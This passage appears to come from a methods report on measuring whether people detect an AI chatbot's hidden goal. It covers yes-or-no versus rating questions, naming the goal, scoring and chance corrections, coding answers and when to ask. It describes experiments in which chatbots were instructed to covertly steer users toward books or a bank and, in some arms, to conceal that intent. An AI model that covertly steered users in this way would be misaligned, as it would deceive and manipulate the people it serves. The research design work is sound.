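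A yes-or-no question seems to avoid these decisions by letting participants make them. The best evidence on how participants decide comes from market research on fast food. Dolnicar, Grün and Leisch (2011), in *Quick, simple and reliable*, asked 148 Australian students whether each of eleven descriptions, such as "yummy" or "greasy", applied to each of six restaurant chains. The students answered yes or no, then a week later rated the same 66 combinations on a six-point scale from "perfectly applies" to "does absolutely not describe".

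The scale has no neutral option, so the obvious way to convert it is to count the top three ratings as "yes" and the bottom three as "no". Dolnicar and colleagues worked out which cut-off best matched each student's own yes-or-no answers, and this one was best for only 59% of students. The best cut-off was higher for another 21%, so that "applies a little bit" corresponded to a "no", and lower for 17%, so that some of the negative ratings corresponded to a "yes".

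Some of this spread is probably noise, because a person's answers change a little from week to week, and a cut-off fitted to them will change too. Still, if people disagree about whether "a little bit greasy" means "greasy", they will probably disagree about whether a passing doubt means "yes, I thought it had a hidden goal". Random assignment should give both arms a similar mix of strict and lenient people, so this disagreement should not bias a comparison between the arms, but it might bias a comparison between two studies with different kinds of participants.

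Dolnicar and colleagues nevertheless favoured yes-or-no questions. The yes-or-no version took four minutes on average, compared with six for the ratings, and 70% of students found it easy, compared with 45% for the ratings. In a small follow-up, people answered the same version twice, and the two formats were equally consistent. Dolnicar and Leisch (2012), in *One legacy of Mazanec*, gave 100 people a yes-or-no version of a similar fast-food questionnaire and 100 others a seven-point version. The yes-or-no answers were quicker and more stable, and they agreed better with other measures taken at the same time.

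I don't think much of this carries over to suspicion. Two minutes over 66 answers is less than two seconds each, which is trivial for a questionnaire with one or two questions about motives. The students also had years to form an opinion about McDonald's, while Maya has had eight messages. And Dolnicar and colleagues recommend yes-or-no questions when the degrees between yes and no aren't needed, but those degrees are a large part of what we want to know about suspicion. *Answer format effects revisited* (Dolnicar and Grun, 2005) reports an earlier experiment in which the effect of the format depended on what the question was measuring.

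### The pull towards "agree"

Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, mention more than a hundred studies of it and three explanations: some people are agreeable by temperament, some defer to the researcher who seems to believe the statement, and some save effort by looking for reasons the statement might be true and stopping when they find one. All three could apply to a participant who has just read that the chatbot may have had a secret goal. Switching to a yes-or-no question doesn't solve the problem, because "yes" is also the agreeable answer.

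If 25% of people in the steered arm of a hidden-goal experiment and 12% in the unsteered arm really suspect something, but one person in ten agrees with any statement, the measured suspicion rates depend on the wording. With the statement "The chatbot had a hidden goal", they are 32.5% and 20.8%. With "The chatbot was only trying to help me", where disagreement counts as suspicion, they are 22.5% and 10.8%. The wording changes each rate by 10 points, but the gap between the arms is 11.7 points in both versions, only slightly below the true 13.

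Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may also help explain why Smith and colleagues' control group rated the same chatbot above the midpoint for both good intentions and biased advice.

Mixing statements that point in opposite directions is a common remedy for people's tendency to agree with everything, though not a great one. Garry and colleagues tried it, but their ten statements split into two clusters by direction, so they couldn't combine them into a single score. Saris and colleagues point out that balancing places people who agree with everything near the middle of the scale, and there is no reason to think they belong there.

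Saris and colleagues prefer item-specific questions, where the options describe the thing being measured. For example, people rate their health from "excellent" to "bad" instead of agreeing or disagreeing that "my health is excellent". They then don't have to translate their answer into a level of agreement, which can be ambiguous. Someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be miserable, or may be happy all the time and think "generally" is too weak, and it isn't obvious which of them should disagree "strongly".

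To compare the formats, Saris and colleagues used four experiments in the European Social Survey, a large survey that interviews representative samples in many countries. People answered the same question twice in different formats, about an hour apart, and random groups got different formats the second time. From the pattern of correlations, Saris and colleagues estimated two quantities for each question. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. Validity, in the narrow sense they use, is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's opinions and not from their habits with that format. Multiplying the two gives quality:

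quality = reliability × validity

The item-specific question about whether doctors discuss treatments with patients had a reliability of 0.74 and a validity of 1, so its quality, the product of the two, was 0.74. One agree-disagree version had a reliability of 0.59 and a validity of 0.62, so its quality was 0.37, meaning that only 37% of the variation in its answers reflected what people thought about doctors.

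| Question | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, statement to agree with or call true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do doctors discuss treatments with patients? | 14 | 0.74 | 0.20 to 0.37 |
| How varied is your work? | 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Should people of the same ethnic group be allowed to immigrate? | 23 | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.44 to 0.48 |
| Is immigration good or bad for the economy? | 23 | 0.76 | 0.21 to 0.44 |
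| Do doctors keep the whole truth from patients? | 14 | 0.21 | 0.20 to 0.48 |

Adding points to an agreement scale didn't help. On immigration and the economy, quality fell from 0.44 with five points to 0.27 with seven and 0.21 with eleven.

The last row is the exception, and its question, whether somebody is concealing something, is the closest to our subject. The item-specific version did very badly, and one of the agree-disagree versions did better. Saris and colleagues think this is because people don't know what doctors withhold, so they have no settled opinion to report. Maya is in a similar position with the chatbot, although she has a particular conversation to think about rather than doctors in general.

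So it is probably better to ask "How likely is it that the chatbot was trying to achieve something it hadn't told you about?", with options from "not at all likely" to "extremely likely", than to use the agree-disagree version, but I wouldn't expect an improvement as large as those in the first four rows. None of these experiments included questions about an AI's motives, but a split-ballot experiment could cheaply compare the two wordings.

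### Choosing between explanations

Research on conspiracy beliefs suggests another way to avoid acquiescence. Clifford and Sullivan wrote two versions of questions about 18 conspiracy theories. Both began by describing an event, such as President Biden making few public appearances. One version then asked whether people agreed with a conspiratorial explanation, such as that he was hiding dementia. The other let them choose the conspiratorial explanation, a conventional one (such as that he wanted the media to focus on his policies), or "unsure". Clifford, Kim and Sullivan had earlier found that fewer people endorse conspiracy theories when given this kind of choice.

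Rating scales can produce much higher rates of belief than choice questions. Snagovsky and Stockemer (2025), in *Does it matter how we measure conspiracy beliefs?*, randomly gave 3,518 Canadians one of three formats: a scale from "very likely" to "not likely at all", a choice between a conspiratorial claim and an alternative, or the same choice with a third option that both were equally likely. The scale produced the highest rates of belief and the three-way choice the lowest, with the scale's rate often around twice as high and sometimes more than three times as high. The scale measured likelihood, not agreement, so replacing agree-disagree wording doesn't by itself lower the rates to those from a choice question.

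Researchers who study conspiracy theories usually have good reason to prefer the lower figure, since they think most of the theories are false and worry about exaggerating support for them. But in the steered arm of a hidden-goal experiment, the suspicious explanation is true. If fewer people endorse it under one format, that format might be reducing careless answers, or it might be leading people to drop a correct suspicion because it includes an innocent explanation they hadn't thought of. "The chatbot favoured Northbank because its app suited your needs" would probably persuade more people than "The chatbot favoured Northbank by chance", so researchers can lower the detection rate by writing a more convincing innocent explanation.

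### Confidence ratings and sliders

A compromise is to ask for a "yes" or "no" and then ask how sure the person is. With three levels of confidence, the answers form a six-step scale from a sure "no" to a sure "yes". The midpoint of the scale separates the participants who said "no" from those who said "yes", and researchers can still test a stricter or more lenient cut-off. Maya, at 40%, might answer "no, but I'm not sure", which is more informative than "no" alone.

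The follow-up question has to specify what the participant should be sure of. "How confident are you?" could refer to whether the chatbot had a hidden goal or to whether she has correctly identified that goal. Everyone should also get the confidence question. If only people who said "yes" get it, the researchers won't learn how unsure the others were, and quick learners may work out that "no" makes the questionnaire shorter.

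A single set of options, such as "definitely", "probably" and "not sure", can combine both steps, as Jakesch and colleagues did. YouGov's *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government* tested a format of this general type, in which people report how certain they are of their answers to political knowledge questions. People were less likely to look up answers with this format than with a multiple-choice question and a follow-up. The test suggests that ordinary survey respondents can report their certainty directly, though looking up answers is hardly a problem when measuring suspicion.

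A slider from 0% to 100% lets Maya report her 40% directly, which fits the definition of suspicion well, but some answers are ambiguous. 50% can mean "the chances are even" or "I have no idea", and if the handle starts in the middle, it can also mean that she never touched it. The extra precision may not be real. In Saris and colleagues' experiment on working conditions, a scale from 0 to 10 had about the same quality as four labelled options. Anyone who wants to report a detection rate also still has to choose a cut-off, now from a hundred possible places.

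No question format makes up for participants who don't read the questions. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes a replication in which an apparent pattern in who tends to agree with statements regardless of their content disappeared when the researchers used a better survey panel. They concluded that inattentive and fraudulent answers had produced the pattern, and that attention checks alone hadn't fully solved the problem.

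### Matching the format to the purpose

For a headline figure such as "a quarter of people noticed", I would use a yes-or-no question or a choice between explanations, followed by a confidence rating. The figure is then based on what participants said. With a rating scale, the figure could count people who ticked "neither agree nor disagree" as having noticed a hidden goal, which is hard to defend. I would report the false-alarm rate from the same question next to the headline figure.

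A graded likelihood question is better for comparing two chatbots or testing whether a warning label makes people warier. It can detect smaller differences, and the absolute level of the ratings matters less when every group gets the same scale. It also suits studies of whether more suspicious people are harder to persuade, since a "yes" would group mild doubts with near-certainty. Yes-or-no questions make more sense when people judge dozens of conversations in a row, because the time saved adds up.

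Researchers should report undecided answers separately for each arm of the study, whichever format they choose. A study that repeats an earlier one should keep its format, even if that format is poor, for at least a random part of the sample. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a rise in measured suspicion is real or comes from the new format.

If there is room for only one question, a rating scale is safer, because researchers can convert ratings to "yes" or "no" afterwards but can't recover ratings from yes-or-no answers. But the converted answers won't exactly match what people would have said if asked a yes-or-no question. For about four in ten of the students studied by Dolnicar and colleagues, the middle of the scale was the wrong place to separate "yes" from "no".

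## What is learned by asking people to name the AI's goal?

A "yes" to a suspicion question shows that a person suspected something, but not what. Maya might say "yes" because the chatbot kept coming back to Northbank, or because she thinks it was collecting details of her finances. The second suspicion is wrong, but a study that counts only "yes" answers would still record it as detection. Goal naming means asking people who report suspicion what they think the AI was trying to achieve. It lets researchers check the suspicion against the AI's actual goal.

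### Two experiments that asked "which one?"

Werner and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues both asked a yes-or-no question, then asked everyone who said "yes" which books the assistant had favoured.

Werner and colleagues ran their experiment in January 2024 with GPT-4, which is now a very old model. Their 528 British participants spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about two Haruki Murakami novels. The chatbot had instructions to favour one of them. Afterwards, 61.2% of participants said it had tried to influence their choice towards a particular book, and 96.3% of those correctly named the book.

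In early 2026, Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 participants choose from a catalogue of 5,495 e-books, most of them with help from one of five recent models. A random fifth of the books each person saw were promoted. The question was "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" People who answered "yes" then saw a list of every book from their session and could tick any number of them. When the model had instructions to push the promoted books hard, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they ticked were promoted. When it also had instructions to hide what it was doing, 14.6% reported bias, and on average 68.0% of the books they ticked were promoted.

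In both experiments, most people who suspected the assistant could say what it was promoting. But the results don't show that people were nearly three times as good at detecting when GPT-4 was promoting something as they were with its successors.

Werner and colleagues told participants that the chatbot represented a seller with "certain preferences about which books they would like to sell more", but not which books those were. One participant in ten also stood to receive a £2 bonus for answering both questions about steering correctly. Anyone who remembered the line about the seller could work out that "yes" was probably the right answer, whatever they had felt during the chat. Salvi and colleagues gave no such hint in the two arms above and didn't pay for correct answers.

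The conversations were also very different. Werner and colleagues' participants had to spend the full ten minutes on the same two novels, and the chatbot mentioned the favoured one about 15 times and the other about 9. Salvi and colleagues' participants could finish as soon as they clicked on a book. Each new search brought up five more books, one of them chosen at random to be promoted, so a suspicious person couldn't look for a common author or publisher behind the recommendations.

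The models' instructions don't explain the gap. Werner and colleagues told GPT-4 to steer subtly, so the closest match is the condition in which Salvi and colleagues told the model to hide its intent. Comparing these two widens the gap to 61.2% against 14.6%.

### Scoring the answers

Strict scoring counts people as detecting the AI's goal only if they report a goal and name it correctly. In Werner and colleagues' study, 61.2% of people reported a goal and 96.3% of those named it correctly, which gives a strict score of 58.9%. Salvi and colleagues report strict scores of 17.9% for active persuasion and 9.5% for the concealment arm.

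Werner and colleagues published a figure of 78.4%, which counts half of the people who had said "no" as correct, because they would have named the right book half the time by luck. This is a sensible way to score a test, since a group that noticed nothing would get 50%, well below 78.4%. But 78.4% isn't a detection rate, because it includes about 100 people who had just said that they didn't notice any attempt to influence them. Comparing it with Salvi and colleagues' 17.9% would be especially misleading, because they gave everyone who reported no bias a score of zero. If they had instead counted a fifth of the people who said "no" as correct, their score would have been about 33%, compared with 20% for guessing.

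Salvi and colleagues' score is the average share of a person's ticks that were correct, so somebody who ticks one promoted book and one ordinary book scores one half. The paper describes the 17.9% as fewer than one in five participants identifying the promoted products, although the score doesn't directly count participants. Ninety people in that arm reported bias, and the number who ticked at least one promoted book could be anywhere from about 72 to 90, or 18% to 22% of the arm.

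The difference is small there, but the choice of rule can matter a lot. *Unimodal statistical learning produces multimodal object-like representations*, a study of how people learn which shapes go together, divided the number of correct pairs a person identified by the total number of correct pairs, and ignored wrong answers. Suppose a shopper saw 20 books, four of them promoted. If she ticks one promoted book and nothing else, she gets 100% under Salvi and colleagues' rule and 25% under the shape study's. If she ticks all 20 books, she gets 20% and 100% respectively. The shape study's rule was meant to avoid underestimating what people knew. In a hidden-goal experiment, it would give high scores to people who accused the assistant of everything.

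### Taking out lucky guesses

Some people who name the right goal are guessing. To estimate how many, suppose that everyone who reports a hidden goal either knows what it is or picks blindly. Let *r* be the share of people who report a goal, *s* the strict score, *c* the chance of a lucky guess and *K* the share who really know. The strict score then consists of the people who know plus the lucky guessers:

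s = K + c × (r − K)

Rearranging this gives:

K = (s − c × r) / (1 − c)

In Werner and colleagues' study, the chance of a lucky guess is 50%, so K = (58.9 − 30.6) / 0.5, or about 57%. In terms of people, about 12 participants named the wrong novel. If they were guessing, about 12 others probably guessed right, and subtracting them lowers the estimated number who knew from 311 to 299.

In the study by Salvi and colleagues, a fifth of the books on the list were promoted, so a person ticking books at random would be correct on 20% of their ticks on average, however many they made.

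| Experiment and arm | Reported steering or bias | Correct, among those who reported it | Strict score | Corrected for luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | 61.2% | 96.3% | 58.9% | 57% |
| Salvi and colleagues, persuasion with labels and a warning | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | 34% |
| Same study, persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 17% |
| Same study, persuasion with concealment | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | 8% |
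| Same study, chatbot that only listed promoted books first | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | 2% |
| Same study, ordinary search page | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | 1% |

The correction makes little difference in the persuasion arms, but it depends on some fairly strong assumptions. One is that everyone who answered wrongly was guessing. If the 12 wrong answers in Werner and colleagues' study came from people who had misread the chatbot and were certain they were right, there were no lucky guessers to remove.

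The correction also assumes that people who don't know the answer pick at random. A shopper with only a vague feeling of bias might instead tick the book she chose. In the persuasion arm, 61.2% of people had chosen a promoted book, so this habit could produce many correct answers. If everybody who didn't know did this, and was as likely as anyone else to have chosen a promoted book, the corrected figure would fall from 17% to 11%. The same assumptions would reduce Werner and colleagues' figure only from 57% to about 54%, because few of their participants named the wrong book.

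The last row of the table is the best reason to ask people to name the goal. It covers the search page, which used no AI and put promoted books at the top of the results. Forty-seven people reported bias, but only 24.4% of the books they ticked were promoted, which is close to what guessing would produce. They may have been thinking of some other bias, such as a preference for bestsellers, or had nothing specific in mind.

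The share of people who reported bias did not differ significantly between this arm and the arm in which the model concealed its intent (11.7% and 14.6%). If Salvi and colleagues had asked only for a "yes" or "no", they would have had no good evidence that people could tell a covert persuader from a search page. But 24.4% and 68.0% of the answers to "which?" were correct, a difference far too large to put down to chance.

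Asking people to name the AI's goal doesn't replace a comparison arm without steering. This study had no such arm, since even the search page promoted books. The groups who get the second question can also be small. Only 59 people in the concealment arm reported bias, and they weren't significantly less accurate at identifying the promoted books than the 90 who reported it in the ordinary persuasion arm. Concealment clearly reduced the number of people who noticed bias, but it's uncertain whether it also made the promoted books harder to identify for those who did notice.

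### Open questions and lists

Both experiments gave people a list to choose from. The alternative is to ask an open question, such as "What do you think the chatbot was trying to achieve?" Smith and colleagues asked a similar question before revealing their chatbot's goal, though only for exploratory analysis.

An open question doesn't suggest an answer, so if Maya writes "It wanted me to open an account with Northbank", the idea is probably hers. But open questions miss a lot. Maya could write "It was helping me compare two banks", which is true, and leave out a suspicion because she didn't realise that the researchers wanted it. A list of possible goals would remind her of it, but would also suggest the idea, and she might choose "It was promoting Northbank" because it sounds more plausible than the other options.

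In research on priming, where exposure to one thing affects how people respond to something else, the two methods can give very different results. In a 1996 experiment, Bargh, Chen and Burrows had students unscramble sentences that contained words associated with old age. These students then walked more slowly down a corridor than students who had seen neutral words. Only one of 19 people seemed aware of any influence, so the experiment became a standard example of unconscious influence.

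Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, using infrared sensors to time them, and found no slowing. They also tested awareness with a funnel, a series of increasingly specific questions. When asked about the sentences, nobody reported noticing anything unusual, and only four of the students who had seen the old-age words (6.66%) said the sentences were about old people. Everyone then chose between pictures of an athlete, an Arab person, a disabled person and an elderly person. Students who had seen the old-age words picked the elderly person more often than chance, and the others picked all four about equally. A second experiment with 50 students gave the same result.

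Doyen and colleagues conclude that most of the students who saw the old-age words were aware of the theme, but a minority who knew the answer would be enough to lift the whole group above chance on their test. They point out that the students were taking a psychology course, which may have made them more suspicious than most people. Still, a researcher who had used only the open questions would have reported almost no awareness.

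The result also casts doubt on the half-credit that Werner and colleagues gave to people who said "no". Half-credit is right only if those people would have done no better than a coin toss when asked which novel the chatbot favoured. Nobody asked them, and they might have done better, as Doyen and colleagues' students did. If 60% of them had answered correctly, that would suggest that about a fifth had picked up the direction of the steering without reporting it. Researchers could find out by asking everyone a question such as "If the chatbot had been favouring one of the banks, which would it have been?"

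A correct answer wouldn't necessarily show suspicion, though. Maya might pick Northbank just because the chatbot talked about it more. Similarly, a student could associate the sentences with old age without thinking anyone was trying to slow them down.

The students who saw neutral words chose evenly, which shows that the picture of the elderly person wasn't simply the most attractive option. A list of goals in a hidden-goal experiment needs the same check. With five options, the chance of a lucky guess may differ from 20%. If 40% of the people in the unsteered arm who choose a goal choose "promoting one of the banks", then 40% is a better estimate of what guessing produces. Researchers can also make the right answer too easy by surrounding it with implausible alternatives, such as "It wanted to learn my mother's maiden name".

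It makes sense to ask the open question first and show the list on a later page, with no way to go back. *Behavioral and electrodermal data on implicit nocebo conditioning*, an experiment in which pictures came before electric shocks of different strengths, used this order. Participants first said in their own words what they thought the research was about, and later saw specific statements, such as that stronger shocks usually followed pictures with a symmetrical figure.

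Researchers can also give hints one at a time and record how many a person needs. *People solve rebuses unwittingly* did this with pairs of pictures whose names combined to form a French word, such as *ver* (worm) and *nid* (nest), which together sound like *vernis* (varnish). The first question was whether people had noticed anything about the pairs. Later questions revealed that the pictures were wordplay and then how the wordplay worked, and the last one asked people to solve an example. Scores ran from 0, for people who gave an example straight away, to 8, for people who never found an answer. People who gave an example after the first hint also said whether they had understood the principle during the task or only afterwards.

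The method would be easy to use in Maya's experiment, and it would distinguish people who mention Northbank unprompted from those who mention it only after learning that some chatbots favour a company. However, each hint makes later answers weaker evidence of what people thought during the conversation.

### Sorting what people write

Answers to open questions need coding, which means sorting them into categories. Five categories should be enough for most hidden-goal experiments.

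| Code | When to use it | What Maya might write |
|---|---|---|
| Right goal | Names the actual goal | "It was trying to get me to choose Northbank" |
| Related goal | Names a similar goal, or gets only part of it right | "I think it was earning commission on something" |
| Wrong goal | Names a specific hidden goal that the AI didn't have | "It was collecting information about my income" |
| Vague unease | Suspects a hidden goal but doesn't name one | "It felt like it was pushing me somehow" |
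| None | Doesn't mention a hidden goal | "It was helping me compare savings accounts" |

Real answers are harder to classify. One participant in the advertising experiment by Tang and colleagues wrote that the chatbot "absolutely was instructed to advertise to me", which clearly names the right goal. Another noticed that it mentioned Marvel in a story but didn't think it was trying to make them like Marvel, so that answer belongs under "none". A third "couldn't really tell whether it was advertising or not" because it seemed to be just giving suggestions. This person considered the right goal but was unsure, and uncertainty is part of suspicion, so two careful coders could easily disagree about the answer unless they had a rule for it.

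The results also depend on which categories researchers combine. *Listeners and Readers Generalize Their Experience With Word Meanings Across Modalities* tested whether seeing or hearing an ambiguous word with one meaning affects how people interpret it later. It counted 23 of 78 people (30%) as aware because they mentioned either the priming or just that some words were ambiguous. Only 12 people (15%) mentioned the priming after the final task.

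The generous rule was the cautious choice in that study because the researchers wanted to show that the effect also occurred in people who had no idea what was going on. *Retuning of Lexical-Semantic Representations*, a similar study, likewise counted partly correct answers as awareness. But a generous rule leads to overestimates of how many people detect a hidden goal, so researchers who borrow a coding scheme from priming research could be falsely reassured.

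Researchers can avoid having to defend a single rule for excluding participants by reporting their results under two. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* did this when it tested whether activities that made people feel caring or powerful affected their economic decisions. One rule excluded people who had understood the intended effect, such as somebody who wrote "The puppies made me nicer". The other also excluded people who thought the activities might have affected them in some unrelated way, as in "the puppies made me happy". The main results were the same under both rules.

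Partial credit is another option when a goal has several parts. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used it to score AI models that were questioned about their own hidden objectives. In one task, the model had to promote a link, make the recommendation look natural, and bring a website more than 5,000 visitors to fund a gaming programme. The score was the share of these three details that the model revealed. For human participants, researchers should leave out any detail that the conversation gave no clue to. Nobody could deduce the gaming programme from a friendly recommendation, so including it would only lower everyone's score.

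Coders shouldn't know which arm an answer came from, because they may read "it kept bringing up Northbank" as suspicion in the steered arm and as a harmless remark in the unsteered arm. They would normally need some idea of the goal to judge whether an answer is right, but researchers can avoid this by having the chatbot favour Northbank for half of the steered arm and the other bank for the rest, as Werner and colleagues did with the two novels. Coders then record only which bank an answer names and what motive it describes, and a computer compares this with the actual goal.

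At least two people should code the answers independently, so that researchers can check how well they agree. Simple percentages are misleading here. Suppose that two coders each put 30% of answers under "right goal" and 70% elsewhere. They would agree on 58% of answers even if they sorted them at random (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa corrects for this, using the same logic as the correction for lucky naming:

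kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 88% of answers, kappa is (0.88 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.71. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Tang and colleagues didn't calculate agreement between coders, because all the coders had helped develop the categories. That is reasonable for describing the range of people's opinions, but less so for reporting a detection rate, which could change if somebody else did the coding.

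Even experts don't always agree well when they code text. Two members of Smith and colleagues' team labelled the manipulative tactics in 100 chatbot replies, and their kappas were between 0.35 and 0.49. Salvi and colleagues got an average kappa of 0.87 for persuasive strategies in book descriptions, after several rounds of coding small samples and refining the definitions. Their lowest kappa, 0.67, was for whether a description was half-hearted, which is a matter of taste. Coders who sort people's suspicions will probably have the most trouble with "related goal" and "vague unease" for the same reason.

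AI models can also do the coding, with mixed results so far. Salvi and colleagues counted a strategy as present only if three different models agreed, and the results agreed with the human coders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Smith and colleagues' AI classifier barely agreed with their human coders, with kappas of 0.11 or less. Researchers using a model should first test it on a sample of the same answers that people have coded.

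### People who are right but can't say why

Strict scoring counts people as having missed the hidden goal if they felt pushed but couldn't say towards what. This is harsh, because a person can suspect a hidden motive without knowing what it is.

People often detect that something is hidden before they can identify it. In *Could masked conceptual primes increase recollection?*, a memory experiment that flashed words too briefly to read easily, 16 of 26 people said they knew there were hidden words, but only 6 of those 16 said they could make any of them out. In the experiment with pictures and electric shocks, 15% of participants correctly guessed that it involved some kind of conditioning but couldn't say more.

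People may find it even harder to point to the evidence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics, and let them flag the turns where it did. Eighty percent flagged no manipulative turns. The study concludes that recognising these tactics and resisting the steering are separate outcomes, so someone who flagged nothing didn't necessarily go along with the AI.

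But vague unease is also what a person might report after an honest conversation, because the question sounded ominous or because they dislike chatbots. Take the earlier hypothetical experiment, in which 90 of 200 people in the steered arm and 50 of 200 in the unsteered arm reported a hidden goal, and suppose that their answers to an open question looked like this:

| Code | Steered arm | Unsteered arm | Gap |
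|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal | 38 | 5 | 16.5 points |
| Related goal | 17 | 10 | 3.5 points |
| Wrong goal | 14 | 16 | −1 point |
| Vague unease | 21 | 19 | 1 point |

The detection rate is 19% if only the right goal counts, 27.5% if related goals count too, and 45% if any suspicion counts. In the unsteered arm, the "right goal" is the one the steered chatbot had. Nearly all of the 20-point gap between the arms comes from people who named the right goal or a related one. Vague unease was about as common in both arms, so here it is weak evidence of steering.

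If vague unease had been much more common in the steered arm, that would be good evidence that people had sensed the steering without working out its purpose. Leaving them out would then make the AI look stealthier than it was. Their unease may not have helped them much, though, because people who don't know that the chatbot favours Northbank can't discount just what it says about Northbank, and have to distrust everything or nothing.

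Researchers can also ask vaguely suspicious people a follow-up question they can answer without knowing the goal, such as "What made you think so?" Maya might have no theory about who was paying the chatbot, but she could still reply that it brought up the other bank's fees twice. The researchers can check that against the transcript.

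## When should the question be asked?

Maya chose a bank before she answered the suspicion question. The researchers could instead have interrupted her halfway through the chat, asked as soon as it ended, or emailed her two weeks later. If they ask earlier, she will have forgotten less, but the question could interfere with more of what she does afterward.

| When they ask | What Maya has to remember | What can go wrong |
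|---|---|---|
| During the chat | Only what she is thinking now | The question changes the rest of the chat and everything after it |
| Right after it, before she chooses | A conversation that ended seconds ago | The question changes her choice |
| After she chooses | The same conversation, a few minutes later | Her choice changes her answer |
| Days or weeks later | The gist, if that | She has forgotten, dropped out or heard something new |

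### Before or after the choice

A question asked right after the chat may prompt Maya to think about the chatbot's motives for the first time. If she then sensibly discounts what it said about Northbank, the experiment would underestimate how much the chatbot steers people who are never asked.

Asking about suspicion may change participants' later responses. This is a general problem with manipulation checks, the questions researchers use to confirm that an experiment put people in the intended state of mind. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes the problem and cites an experiment in which sadness lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, but not if the researchers had first asked about their feelings. The question apparently led people to connect their sadness with its real cause. In other experiments, the check seems to have created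 the effect. The ease of a memory task influenced people's later judgements only when they had first rated how easy it was.

Asking after the choice avoids this, but Hauser and colleagues warn that people may then infer their feelings from what they did. Someone who has just punished another person in an experiment may conclude that he was angry. Maya picked Northbank, so she may decide that she can't have been very suspicious. A customer who rejected it may decide that she saw through the chatbot.

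For example, in an invented steered arm of 200 people, suspicion has no effect on anyone's choice. But after choosing, 12 suspicious people who picked Northbank play down their doubts, and 12 unsuspicious people who rejected it decide they had doubts all along.

| | Chose Northbank | Chose the other bank | Share choosing Northbank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious during the chat | 48 | 32 | 60% |
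| Not suspicious during the chat | 72 | 48 | 60% |
| Reported suspicion afterwards | 36 | 44 | 45% |
| Reported none afterwards | 84 | 36 | 70% |

The detection rate is 40% either way, so readers can't spot the problem from that figure. But suspicion now appears to have protected people when it didn't. Werner and colleagues found that steering had less effect on shoppers who had noticed it, and the same problem could explain some of that difference.

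### Does question order matter in practice?

Several large studies suggest that order matters less than all this implies. Kane and Barabas (2018), in *No Harm in Checking*, repeated a series of published experiments, placing a factual question about the material just before or just after the main outcome measure. They found little evidence that asking it first distorted the results. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* reports five surveys with 15,159 people, in which experiments were randomly placed early, in the middle or late, and the estimated effects were stable. However, *Where to place sensitive questions* found that the position of prejudice measures did affect experimental results, though inconsistently, and that the measures themselves were fairly robust.

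We can conclude little about suspicion from these findings. In Maya's study, a factual check might be "Which two banks did the chatbot compare?", which gives her no information about the chatbot's motives. Moving a whole experiment to a later page is also very different from putting a question about hidden goals between a conversation and the choice that conversation was meant to influence.

*Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis* (2021) is more directly relevant. Mediation analysis tests whether a treatment works through an intermediate state, for example whether a warning label protects people by making them suspicious. The study repeated an earlier experiment and showed that question order can change the conclusions about the intermediate state even when the treatment's overall effect is similar. Similarly, the invented table above has the right totals but shows the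 wrong relationship.

A question may also make people suspicious without changing the outcome. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed, and one group knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably less than in the standard version. But the true difference could plausibly have been anything from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more, so the warning might have removed a good part of the effect. Learning that a shopping assistant may be on commission also gives Maya a better reason to ignore its advice than the people in the study had, because they knew to expect an open argument backed by evidence.

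The safest default is therefore to measure the choice or belief first and ask about suspicion immediately afterwards. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* used roughly this order. Participants read about a fictional medical treatment, immediately said whether they would license it and why, and later in the survey judged whether the text aimed to persuade or inform them.

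Researchers can test whether order matters in their own experiment by randomising it. Hauser and colleagues recommend either doing this or leaving out the manipulation check for some people in each arm, but almost nobody does either. They examined 614 articles in five psychology journals and found manipulation checks in 204. In 180 of those, the check was verbal and always came at the same point.

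Testing whether the order of the questions matters can require a large sample. Suppose steering raises the share of people who choose Northbank by 20 percentage points when the suspicion question comes after the choice, but by only 10 when it comes before. With 200 people in each of the four groups (steered or not, asked before or after), the margin of error on the 10-point difference between those effects would be about plus or minus 14 points. Detecting the difference reliably would take around 3,000 people in total. A smaller study can still randomise the order, but finding no significant difference wouldn't show that the order had no effect.

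### Why open questions come first

Researchers usually move from open to specific questions about suspicion, as in the funnel that Doyen and colleagues used, because a specific question can influence later answers. They might first ask "How would you describe the conversation?", then whether anything about the AI's answers seemed odd, then whether the AI had an undisclosed goal, and finally what that goal was.

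An open question also reveals less about what the researchers are measuring. Hauser and colleagues note that people asked to write about an experience generally don't know what researchers will look for in the text, whereas a scale labelled "How anxious do you feel?" makes it obvious that they are measuring anxiety.

Earlier questions may also affect indirect measures more than direct ones. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) compared direct questions with list experiments, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. A random half get a list with one extra, sensitive item, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of how common that item is. One study put the direct questions first and another put the lists first. The answers to the direct questions were very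 similar in both, but the estimates from the lists differed. This is only weak support for putting the vaguer question first, because these were separate studies and a list experiment isn't much like an open question.

Asking open questions first can also bias answers to the direct question about suspicion. A participant who has just written three friendly sentences about the chatbot may be reluctant to accuse it of anything on the next page. Researchers could check for this effect by giving a random fifth of the sample the direct question without the open ones.

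### A worked example with 1,035 people

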